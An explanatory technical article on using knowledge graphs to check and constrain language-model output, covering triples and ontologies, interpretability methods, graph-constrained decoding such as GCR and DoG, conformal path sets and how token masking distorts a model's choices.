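# Using knowledge graphs to monitor and constrain the output of large language models

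## What is a knowledge graph, and how can it serve as a readable layer over a language model?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as labelled links between named things. For example, a link labelled "treats" might join ibuprofen to pain. Search engines, online shops and banks use such graphs because a person can read each fact and a program can look it up. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present use to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also hold a great deal of factual knowledge, but nobody can read it directly. They also produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source they should have followed does not support. Researchers have therefore tried to use knowledge graphs, which people can read,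 to oversee language models.

### How a language model writes

Most language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers, from all the tokens so far. For every token $y$ in its vocabulary, it then computes a score, or logit, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is a list of numbers learned for that token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities $p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ for the next token given the earlier ones. A program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also describes diffusion language models, which instead learn to fill in masked positions and can fill several at once.

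Training adjusts the model's billions of weights so that the token that comes next in the training text gets a high probability. A model trained on enough medical text will tend to complete "Patients on warfarin should avoid" with "ibuprofen". The fact behind that completion is parametric knowledge, meaning that it is in the weights rather than in text a user supplies. But no single entry in the weights corresponds to that fact, because the training objective rewards good predictions however the model produces them.

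Examining individual neurons is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$, by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). This works because most features are inactive on most inputs. However, overlapping features interfere with one another, so it is hard to predict what changing one of them will do (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026). Superposition remains a working theory. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which relies on the idea to study Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as useful in practice but little tested.

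### Triples, paths and ontologies

In a knowledge graph, by contrast, each fact has its own entry. The basic unit is the triple, written (first entity, relation, second entity). Formally, as *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (2025) sets out, a graph consists of three sets: its entities $E$, its relations $R$ and its triples $T$. The triples are a selection from all the possible combinations of entity, relation and entity, or $T \subseteq E \times R \times E$. Four triples are enough for a small medical graph:

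- (ibuprofen, treats, pain)
- (paracetamol, treats, pain)
- (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin)
- (warfarin, is a, anticoagulant)

A path is a chain of triples in which each triple starts where the previous one ended. Each triple counts as one hop, so the path from ibuprofen to warfarin to anticoagulant has two hops. Following this path shows that ibuprofen interacts with an anticoagulant, a warning that neither triple contains on its own.

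An ontology defines which types of entity exist and which relations may join them. In this example, it might state that *treats* links a drug to a symptom, and that *interacts with* links two drugs and holds in both directions. Software can then derive (warfarin, interacts with, ibuprofen), which nobody entered, by reversing (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). Five entities and three relations allow 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 triples. Most are nonsense, such as (pain, treats, warfarin), and a program can use the ontology to reject these.

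A knowledge graph with a schema does not automatically detect errors. In OWL, a widely used ontology language, software uses a rule such as "only drugs treat things" to infer new facts. Given (pain, treats, warfarin), it infers that pain is a drug. It finds a contradiction only if the schema also states that nothing can be both a drug and a symptom. Hogan and colleagues distinguish a semantic schema, which software uses to derive new facts, from a validating schema, which it uses to check existing ones. Anyone who wants to use a graph to catch a model's errors needs to know which kind of schema it has.

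Three knowledge graphs recur in the research. Wikidata, which volunteers have edited since 2012, is the largest open knowledge graph, with over 120 million entities according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025). Freebase, an earlier community database that Google closed in 2016, is still used in experiments. *COREKG* (2026), for example, used a version with 1.9 billion triples. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges 195 medical vocabularies. Its May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts under 18.06 million names, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). Having about five names per concept helps explain why entity linking, deciding which entity in the graph a word or phrase refers to, is a separate task.

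Real graphs also hold more than triples. Wikidata's editors can attach qualifiers to a statement, such as the dates when it was true, and a program that reads only the triple misses this context. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counted 1.62 billion Wikidata statements at the start of 2025, about 20% of them with qualifiers.

### What a missing link means

Suppose a program searches the example graph for a painkiller with no recorded link to an anticoagulant and returns paracetamol. How reassuring this is depends on what the missing link between paracetamol and warfarin means. Under the closed-world assumption, which many ordinary databases adopt, a fact missing from the data is treated as false, so the program can report that the two drugs do not interact. Under the open-world assumption, the missing fact is treated as unknown, so the program can report only that it found no recorded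 interaction.

Hogan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tourist board's graph of Chile that contains no flight between Arica and Viña del Mar. The board can conclude that no such flight exists only if it knows that its list of flights is complete. They consider the open-world assumption the most appropriate default for large, incomplete graphs.

The open-world assumption is still an awkward default, because it can prevent a program from ever answering "no". *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes this problem in a graph of ecological research. The forms describing each publication let researchers choose "none" for the groups of organisms they had studied. The graph represented that answer as a missing link, which under the open-world assumption doesn't rule out that the publication covered some organisms. The project ran out of time to find an appropriate solution. One remedy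 is to declare part of a graph complete, which Hogan and colleagues call the local closed-world assumption. Another is to record the negative fact explicitly, as OWL permits. Someone must therefore know either that the data are complete or that the negative fact is true.

When we use a graph to check a model's output, this choice determines whether we label a claim missing from the graph "false" or "unsupported". How often claims are missing depends on the graph's coverage, which is the share of relevant true facts it contains.

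### Concepts found in a model and concepts fixed beforehand

A knowledge graph can act as a concept layer over a language model. This layer is a readable set of concepts and links, and people map the model's training, output or inner states to it. Inner states are the hardest to map. Researchers can search a trained model for concepts it has already formed, or fix the concepts beforehand and build the model around them.

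The simplest search tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. If a probe can predict from $h$ whether a text concerns anticoagulants, then $h$ contains that information, but the model may not use it. Madsen and colleagues emphasize this distinction and cite work in which probes recovered information that the model did not use in its predictions.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept to look for. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

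$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. People or another language model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that researchers split one layer of 512 neurons into over 4,000 features, and later extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet.

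It is doubtful that these are *the* model's concepts, because a second run may produce different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared runs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting point. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more stable in the much older GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so neither figure is a general rate.

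Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted features and measured how much the model's next-token predictions worsened. Removing stable features did much more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the instability, because the features that matter most to prediction tend to be stable, but it does not show that the labels are right. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing a model's real computations from narratives that people impose on them as one of the field's key challenges.

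Choosing the concepts in advance avoids having to search for them. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must first score a set of named concepts and then predict its answer from those scores. Information those concepts don't cover may be lost, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and accuracy can suffer.

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) adds a layer of this kind to an existing model and takes its concepts from the category graph of English Wikipedia. An algorithm works down from the top category, favouring subcategories that separate a sample of texts better than their parents do, until it has selected 100. The first part of the model converts each category's name or description into a direction $\hat{c}_i$. The new layer replaces the model's internal vector $l$ with the 100 products $\hat{c}_i \cdot l$, which a person can read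 as similarities to named categories. It then maps these products back into the original space for the remaining layers. Reducing the vector from 384 numbers to 100 loses some information, so a short round of training adapts the later layers to the lost information.

With a general-purpose set of concepts, accuracy barely changed, going from 91.63% to 91.78% on classifying news articles and from 90.78% to 90.44% on judging whether reviews were positive. But the model had only six layers, and it turned sentences into vectors for classification. It did not generate text, which would be much harder to do using only 100 categories.

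Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, went much further with Steerling-8B, a text-writing model of 8 billion parameters that they trained from the start with more than 33,000 named concepts. Its architecture splits every logit exactly into contributions from concepts plus a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the amount that concept $c$ adds to the score of token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Concepts accounted for 0.876 of the total logit magnitude, but this includes unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, so the share from named concepts is smaller. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) listed as an open problem whether networks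 could be made interpretable by default with only a small penalty. Steerling-8B is decent evidence that they can, at least at this size.

Steerling-8B also blurs the distinction between found and designed concepts. Before its training began, a language model tagged 44 million passages and software grouped the tags into 33,000 concepts, so nobody wrote them by hand. A variable's name doesn't guarantee that it represents only that concept. One labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender, a problem that Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage.

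A more basic limit for checking facts is that a list of concepts contains no relations. Steerling-8B's readout might show that an "anticoagulants" concept raised the score of the word "ibuprofen", but that would fit a sentence recommending the drug as well as one warning against it. Telling the two apart requires something like the triple (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) and a text to compare with it.

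### Where a graph can act

In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) classifies the places where concepts can enter a language model by the stage at which they come in and by whether they arise from the model's own representations or from an outside resource such as a knowledge graph.

| Stage | Concepts from within the model | Concepts from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting one shared target for several wordings of the same meaning | Adding information about entities or word senses to the training |
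| Architecture | Bottlenecks whose concepts come from a model | Graphs fused with the model's layers; bottlenecks with human-defined concepts |
| Generation | Grouping possible next tokens into concepts | Reasoning steps that follow a graph |
| Checks afterwards | Sparse autoencoders | Comparing a finished answer with a graph |

*From Found to Designed* is a position paper arguing that developers should design concepts into models. It reports no experiments, and Shani describes the grid as illustrative and almost certainly incomplete. The paper is still useful for showing that outside knowledge can enter at every stage, under names as different as "entity injection" and "hallucination verification", and that no common benchmark compares the results. Shani leaves open whether human categories are the right ones to impose on a model.

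Shani judges that checks made after the fact give the weakest guarantee that what they find is really there. The evidence for this is the instability of sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a model's internals. Programs that compare a finished answer with a graph should be judged separately, because they do not try to describe the internals. Their weak points are the graph itself and the matching of text to it.

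Most attempts to oversee models with graphs do not change the model's architecture. During generation, software can forbid any token that would lead off the graph's paths, which is called graph-constrained decoding. After the model answers, a program can split the answer into single claims and look each one up. The program works as a guardrail if it can also block or change the answer before the user sees it. During training, part of the reward for the model's reasoning can come from a known path in the graph. A graph can also generate tests, though Shani's map has no separate row for this use. The third triple of the example becomes the question "Which drug does ibuprofen interact with?", and the answer shows whether the model has learned that fact.

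*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), sorts graph methods by the component that carries out each operation. In some systems, the language model itself proposes a chain of relations to follow. In others, the graph narrows the model's choice of tokens, or outside software runs a query and returns the result. All of these systems can display the same path to the user, but in the first kind, the model may have made it up.

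### What an overseer hopes to gain

The most obvious benefit of a knowledge graph is that people can read the reasons given for an answer. An answer that advises a patient taking warfarin to avoid ibuprofen can include the triple that supports it, and a pharmacist can judge that triple without knowing anything about neural networks. If the answer cites a longer path, software can confirm that every step exists in the graph, a property called path validity. Faithfulness is a different property, which requires that the stated reasoning produced the answer, though many papers use "faithfulness" for both. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and a valid path can likewise accompany an answer without having produced it.

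A graph is also easy to update. When researchers discover a new drug interaction, an editor can add one triple, and every program that consults the graph can then use it. *WiDiff* (2026) explains that a Wikidata statement can carry references to its sources and a rank, so editors can keep a fact that used to be true while marking the current one as preferred. However, updating the graph does not change the language model's weights, so a model that answers without consulting the graph may keep repeating the old fact.

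A knowledge graph can also be more independent of the model it checks than a second language model would be. A second model is convenient, but it probably learned from much of the same text as the first and may share its mistakes. A triple that a pharmacologist entered by hand depends on neither model. This independence is reduced if a language model built the graph from documents, or if one has to decide that "her blood thinner" in an answer means warfarin, because the check then relies partly on the kind of system it is meant to monitor.

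## How can a graph restrict what a model writes, and what does that guarantee?

A language model picks each token from a list of probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program removes every token that would break a rule from that list before each pick. Developers mostly use this technique to make models produce well-formed data files. If the rule is that the text must follow a path in a knowledge graph, the model can't write a chain of facts that is missing from the graph, but it can still write one that is irrelevant to the question.

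### Keeping a model on the graph's paths

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, applied this idea in a system they call GCR. Suppose someone asks it, "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?" GCR first links the entities in the question to the graph, which here means finding the entry for warfarin. It then collects every path of up to two hops that starts there. Take the earlier medical graph, including the derived triple (warfarin, interacts with, ibuprofen). Leaving aside paths that double back to warfarin, the graph offers three:

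- warfarin → interacts with → ibuprofen
- warfarin → interacts with → ibuprofen → treats → pain
- warfarin → is a → anticoagulant

GCR turns each path into a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores all the lines in a prefix tree. Lines that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they diverge:

```
warfarin
 ├── interacts with ── ibuprofen ──┬── (end)
 │                                 └── treats ── pain ── (end)
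 └── is a ── anticoagulant ── (end)
```

While the model writes a path, a program tracks its position in the tree and permits only tokens that continue a branch. If $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the path, the mask is

$$C_G(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1 \ldots w_i \text{ begins some path in the tree} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the model's score for a path $w$ followed by an answer $a$ to the question $q$ is

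$$P(a, w \mid q) = P(a \mid q, w)\,\prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i})\; C_G(w_i \mid w_{<i}).$$

As an example of the mask, suppose each name is a single token and that, after "warfarin", the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "treats", 0.3 to "interacts with", 0.1 to "is a" and 0.2 to everything else. The tree continues only with "interacts with" and "is a", so the program sets all the other probabilities to zero and rescales these two to 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the model writes "interacts with" and then gives "aspirin" by far the highest probability. Aspirin does interact with warfarin, but this graph doesn't record the fact, so "ibuprofen" is the only token allowed. After that, the model can end the path or continue to "treats" and "pain".

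The mask applies only while the model writes the path. The factor $P(a \mid q, w)$ contains no $C_G$, so the model writes its provisional answer freely. GCR uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, to produce ten paths, each with a provisional answer. A second, general-purpose model such as ChatGPT then receives the question, the paths and the provisional answers, and writes the final answer without a mask.

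Masking requires access to a model's scores at every step, which companies rarely offer for their commercial models. Using two models avoids this problem, because a small open model can write the paths and a commercial one can combine them. Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write the paths and fine-tuned it on questions paired with correct answers and paths from the graph.

The two-hop limit keeps the tree manageable. If every entity had 50 links, there would be 2,500 two-hop paths from a starting point but 6.25 million four-hop paths. However, the tree omits any path longer than two hops, even if answering the question requires one.

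### What the constraint contributes

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), two question sets used with the Freebase graph. CWQ's questions are harder, requiring up to four hops. With ChatGPT as the second model, GCR gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 92.2% and 75.8%. ChatGPT alone scored 59% on WebQSP.

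This measure, the hit rate, is lenient because wrong answers listed beside the right one don't lower the score. F1 penalizes both wrong and missing answers, and GCR's best F1 scores were lower, at 74.1% on WebQSP and 61.7% on CWQ.

These scores reflect the whole system, including the graph, the fine-tuning and the second model. To isolate the effect of the constraint, Luo and colleagues switched it off and checked how many of the correct answers came with a valid path. With the constraint, all of them did, as the design ensures. Without it, the share fell to 62.4% on WebQSP and 48.1% on CWQ, although accuracy on CWQ barely changed.

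On CWQ, more than half of the correct answers from the unconstrained system came with a path at least partly absent from the graph. An overseer who trusted those paths because the answers were right would have been misled. The constraint eliminates such paths, but the model evidently didn't need a valid path to reach a correct answer. It may have answered from parametric knowledge, or followed a nearly correct path but got one relation's name wrong. An invalid path may also be true, since the missing step could be a fact that Freebase lacks.

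The fine-tuning matters much more to accuracy. When Luo and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the fine-tuned path model with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model given only a few examples in its prompt, the hit rate on WebQSP fell to 28%, less than half of what ChatGPT achieved without a graph. The two models differ in more than their access to the graph, but the result still shows that keeping a model on valid paths is not enough to make its answers good.

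### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues describe GCR's reasoning as free of hallucination. This is correct for the path if hallucination means departing from the graph. A program checks each token against the tree, which contains only paths from the graph, so a finished path cannot include an invented triple. Establishing this requires no experiment beyond checking that the software works.

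The claim does not extend to the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the path constraint applies neither to GCR's provisional answers nor to the step that combines them. The path model could write "warfarin → interacts with → ibuprofen" and then answer "paracetamol", and the tree would not prevent it. The second model could also ignore all ten paths.

A valid path can also be irrelevant to the question. If the question is "Which painkiller is safe to take with warfarin?", the path from warfarin to ibuprofen is still valid, but a system that takes the path's last entity as the answer would recommend a dangerous combination. Luo and colleagues report irrelevant paths among GCR's failures. They also used a separate prompt to have a language model rate how logically a path leads from the question to the answer, which the tree cannot show.

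The guarantee also doesn't cover linking, the first step, which matches names in the question to entities in the graph. If that step had matched "warfarin" to a rat poison of the same name, every path would be valid but about the wrong substance. GCR's prompt lists the entities mentioned in the question, so the benchmark scores don't measure how often a system would link ordinary users' questions incorrectly. The guarantee also doesn't establish that a path faithfully reflects the model's reasoning, since the mask controls only what the model writes.

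### Extending the constraint one triple at a time

GCR fixes its tree before the model starts writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, update theirs after every triple, which removes the need to list all long paths in advance. For the warfarin question, their method (DoG) begins with the triples that contain warfarin:

- (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin)
- (warfarin, is a, anticoagulant)

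DoG builds a prefix tree from these and masks every other token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. After the model writes the interaction triple, DoG removes the mask so that the model can comment freely on what it has found. The program also adds every triple that contains ibuprofen to the tree, including (ibuprofen, treats, pain). When the model produces a marker that opens a new triple, DoG applies the mask again, using the larger tree. The triple (paracetamol, treats, pain) remains unavailable until the model has visited pain.

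Li and colleagues call the result a well-formed chain, meaning that every triple in it exists in the graph and shares an entity with the question or an earlier triple. A chain is looser than a path because it can branch and use a triple in either direction. Answering a question that compares two people requires branching, since the facts about each person form separate branches.

DoG requires no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues instead put the graph into the prompt (about 120 triples per question for WebQSP and CWQ), together with three worked examples. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same prompt with and without DoG's mask. Keeping one chain at a time, DoG raised the share of questions whose top answer was correct by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points on WebQSP, 2.3 to 3.4 on CWQ, and 2.3 to 3.1 on 2WikiMultihop, whose questions all need several facts.

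The gains are consistent but small, and the test conditions favoured the method. Li and colleagues removed questions whose answer did not appear in the graph, because the models tended to answer those from their training instead. For 2WikiMultihop, another language model had extracted the graph from text passages, so a triple counted as "valid" if it matched that model's output.

Some 2WikiMultihop questions come with a reference chain of triples, which makes it possible to measure relevance as well as validity. Without the mask, 11% to 20% of the triples the models wrote were ill-formed, and with it none were. But even with the mask, the overlap with the reference triples, measured by F1, was only 69% to 80%. For Llama on questions with more than two steps, the mask raised F1 from 67% to 80%. For Gemma on the same questions, it removed all the ill-formed triples, 11% of the total, but F1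 rose only from 68.1% to 68.8% because Gemma mostly replaced them with valid triples that the question didn't call for.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used a separately trained program to cut each CWQ graph down to the parts most likely to matter, then ran DoG on what was left. Validity was perfect before and after, but accuracy rose by 7.5 to 10.7 points, about three times as much as the mask had added. However, the program had been trained on CWQ, and the same treatment slightly lowered accuracy on WebQSP. Li and colleagues also found that a program trained on Freebase transferred poorly to a graph with different relation names.

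### Restricting the type of answer

An ontology can remove some irrelevant paths. The question "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?" asks for a drug, so a path that ends in "pain" cannot answer it. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that predicts the type of the answer and then restricts the last hop to relations that can lead to that type. The method derives the map of types and relations from the knowledge graph, so nobody has to write a complete ontology first. In *Faico*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine schema-constrained decoding with a search of the graph. They report more accurate and complete answers than earlier methods, with less delay.

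GCR's mask checks whether a particular path exists in the graph, whereas a type constraint checks whether a path of that kind could answer the question. The type check therefore depends on predicting what type of answer the question asks for. If the program wrongly decides that the question asks for a symptom, it will discard the correct path.

Checking types also cannot establish that a path is relevant to the question. The answer to both "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?" and "Which painkiller is safe with warfarin?" is a drug, so the path to ibuprofen passes the type check for both, even though ibuprofen correctly answers only the first question and would be a harmful answer to the second.

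### Attaching a probability to a set of paths

A system can return several paths instead of trying to pick the right one, and state how often such a set will contain a correct answer. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole paths in a knowledge graph.

In Lin and colleagues' system, a search program walks through the graph, guided by relation names that a language model suggests, so every path it returns is valid. The system does not mask the model's tokens. A small network scores each path, with lower scores for better paths. For each calibration question, which has a known answer, Lin and colleagues then record the lowest score of any path that ends at a correct answer, or infinity if the search found no such path.

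Suppose the aim is to be wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. With $n$ calibration questions, the standard rule sorts the recorded scores and sets the threshold $\tau$ at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

WebQSP has 283 calibration questions, so for $\alpha = 0.3$ the threshold is the 199th lowest score. For a new question, the system returns the end points of all the paths that score $\tau$ or less. The guarantee is that this set $\mathcal{A}_q$ includes at least one of the correct answers $\mathcal{Y}_q$ with probability

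$$P(\mathcal{A}_q \cap \mathcal{Y}_q \neq \emptyset) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. If so, the new question's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The assumption is reasonable for a benchmark split at random, but it fails if a system calibrated on trivia questions is then used to answer questions in a pharmacy.

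Lin and colleagues explain why an earlier approach, which set a threshold at each hop, violated the assumption. The first-hop threshold depends on all the calibration questions together, and it determines which entities the second hop can start from. Each question's second-hop scores therefore depend on the other questions. For "Where did the director of *Inception* study?", if the first hop drops Christopher Nolan, the second hop cannot reach his university, whatever its threshold. UaG, which calibrates hop by hop, missed its coverage target on CWQ whenever that target was 50% or more.

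With $\alpha = 0.3$, which guarantees 70% coverage, the sets from Lin and colleagues' system contained a correct answer for 76.8% of WebQSP questions and 76.6% of CWQ questions. The sets averaged 18 answers on WebQSP and 24 on CWQ. UaG's sets on WebQSP averaged 99 answers and included a correct one slightly less often. A set of 18 candidate drugs with a 77% chance of including a suitable one would be of little use to a pharmacist, and Lin and colleagues tested no coverage level above 70%.

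If the search misses the correct answer for more than a fraction $\alpha$ of questions, $\tau$ becomes infinite, and even returning every path found will not reach the target. This may be why a version of the system without the trained scoring network fell short of 70% on two smaller benchmarks, despite using the same calibration. A path counts as correct if it ends at a correct answer, even if it gets there through irrelevant facts, so the guarantee does not cover whether the paths are good reasons for the answers.

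### How masking distorts a model's choices

Irrelevant paths are partly caused by masking itself. The mask checks only whether the graph permits the next token, so the model can start a path whose only permitted continuations are ones to which it assigns very low probability.

Suppose a path can start with relation A or relation B. The model gives A a probability of 0.6, but after A, the continuations that the graph allows have a total probability of only 0.01. The model gives B a probability of 0.4, and after B, the allowed continuations have a total probability of 0.9.

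| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a valid continuation | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of both | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Share of all valid probability | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Share chosen when masking step by step | 60% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and a program then discarded every invalid path, A would make up 1.6% of what remained. With step-by-step masking, A makes up 60%. Both openings pass the mask because each has some valid continuation. After A, the program removes 99% of the model's probability and scales the remaining 1% up to 100%. The earlier example has the same structure. The model may have written "interacts with" because "aspirin" was the likely next word, and when the mask removed "aspirin", the model could no longer choose a different relation.

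*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. Let $Z_i(s)$ be the total probability that the model puts on permitted tokens at step $i$ of a text $s$. For two valid texts $s$ and $s'$, masking changes their relative probability to

$$\frac{P_{\text{mask}}(s)}{P_{\text{mask}}(s')} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \cdot \frac{\prod_i Z_i(s')}{\prod_i Z_i(s)}.$$

In the example, the model's ratio of A to B without masking is 0.006 / 0.36, or 1 to 60. Masking multiplies this by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, to give 3 to 2. Masking most favors the texts for which it removes the most probability from the model's predictions.

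A mask can distort a model's output even when the model gives every string the same probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers a model that writes three binary digits at random, under the rule that exactly one must be a 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. But the mask permits either digit at the start, so half of all strings begin with 1 and must become 100. The other two strings each appear a quarter of the time. Similarly, in a graph, a relation that leads to a single entity can receive as much probability as one that leads to hundreds.

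The damage depends on how much probability the mask removes. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the distortion adds up over the steps and becomes large when the permitted tokens have a low probability at many of them. Their example is a model that would begin "The answer is" but has to open with a curly bracket. This could also explain GCR's result without fine-tuning. An ordinary model has little tendency to write Freebase's relation names, so the mask would have to override it constantly. Fine-tuning moves the model's probability onto graph paths, which leaves the mask less to remove. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary model didn't know which relations were relevant, and Luo and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

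### How far beam search helps

Beam search can avoid the trap because it doesn't commit to one opening. With room for two partial paths, it would keep both A and B, finish both, and compare them. Under the model's original probabilities, B scores 0.36 and A scores 0.006, so the search picks B. But if the program rescales the probabilities after masking, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, and the search still picks A.

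Beam search also has to keep the right opening until its advantage becomes visible. If ten openings like A each have a probability of 0.095 and one like B has 0.05, a beam with ten places keeps the ten bad openings and drops the good one at the first step. Widening the beam makes this less likely but takes more computation.

Keeping more chains has brought modest gains. When Li and colleagues kept three chains instead of one, accuracy on CWQ rose by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. On WebQSP, where few questions need more than one hop, two of the three models gained 0.3 points or less. GCR gets a further benefit from its ten paths because the second model reads them all and can ignore the poor ones, though it can't recover a relevant path that the beam has dropped.

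To correct this completely, the program would have to multiply the probability of each permitted token by the probability that the unconstrained model would then finish validly. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.01 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 for B, which restores the right proportions. The prefix tree shows which continuations exist but not their probabilities under the model. The program could have the model score every whole path in a tree with three paths, but doing so for thousands would take a lot of computation. Another exact method is to let the model write without constraints and discard invalid paths. This would take just under three attempts on average here, but far more if valid paths were rare.

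Showing the model the graph in advance is a partial remedy that takes less computation. DoG's prompt normally contains the whole graph for the question. When Li and colleagues showed the models only the triples the mask currently allowed, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on each of the three benchmarks, while Llama's and Gemma's changed by less than 4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that seeing distant parts of the graph helps a model choose its early steps well.

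### When constraints help and when they harm

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Most of the dispute concerns data formats such as JSON, but it is relevant to graphs because both use the same masking. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues reviewed the dispute in October 2026 and tried to settle it.

Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that models reasoned worse when writing JSON than when writing free text. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model loses some of its problem-solving ability if its grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning. Reddy and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the distortion described above. The software company dottxt objected that the comparisons were unfair, and Lee and colleagues argued in 2026 that most of the harm came from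 prompts that asked for a different format, rather than from the mask.

Nguyen and colleagues side with the latter view, with a proof and a set of experiments. The proof holds the prompt $x$, the reasoning $R$ and the required format fixed, and applies the mask only to the final answer. If the correct answer $Y^*$ satisfies the constraint, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R),$$

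because each $Z_t$, the total probability of the permitted tokens along the way to the correct answer, is at most 1. Masking can therefore only raise the chance of sampling the correct answer.

This is consistent with the example of A and B. Suppose that B is the correct answer. Without a mask, the model produces B 36% of the time, and most of its other outputs are invalid. With the mask, it produces B 40% of the time, so masking helps a little, as the proof requires. But the probability of A, which is wrong, rises from 0.6% to 60%. Step-by-step masking is thus better than doing nothing but much worse than the ideal of discarding invalid outputs, which would have given B 98.4% of the time. It also turns obviously invalid outputs into ones that look acceptable, which an overseer may well consider worse.

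The experiments tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics and on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. In one comparison on the puzzle, six models reasoned freely, and Nguyen and colleagues then extracted the final answer from the same reasoning with and without a constraint. The constraint raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Most of the models did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues attributed that gap to the prompt and format.

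Most of the gain came from validity constraints, which encode something known about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. These added up to 17.4%. Constraints on format alone helped less, since the models usually followed the format anyway. Some of the benefit came from making answers easier to extract, because the scoring counted a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it from the text.

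A mask that permits only drugs in the graph as final answers would be a validity constraint, and the proof would apply to it as long as the graph contained the right drug. GCR's mask instead restricts the reasoning and leaves the answer free. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis gives no general guarantee for reasoning constraints. Such a constraint makes results worse if it rules out all the good reasoning and better if it leaves only good reasoning. In the usual case between these extremes, it can make results better or worse.

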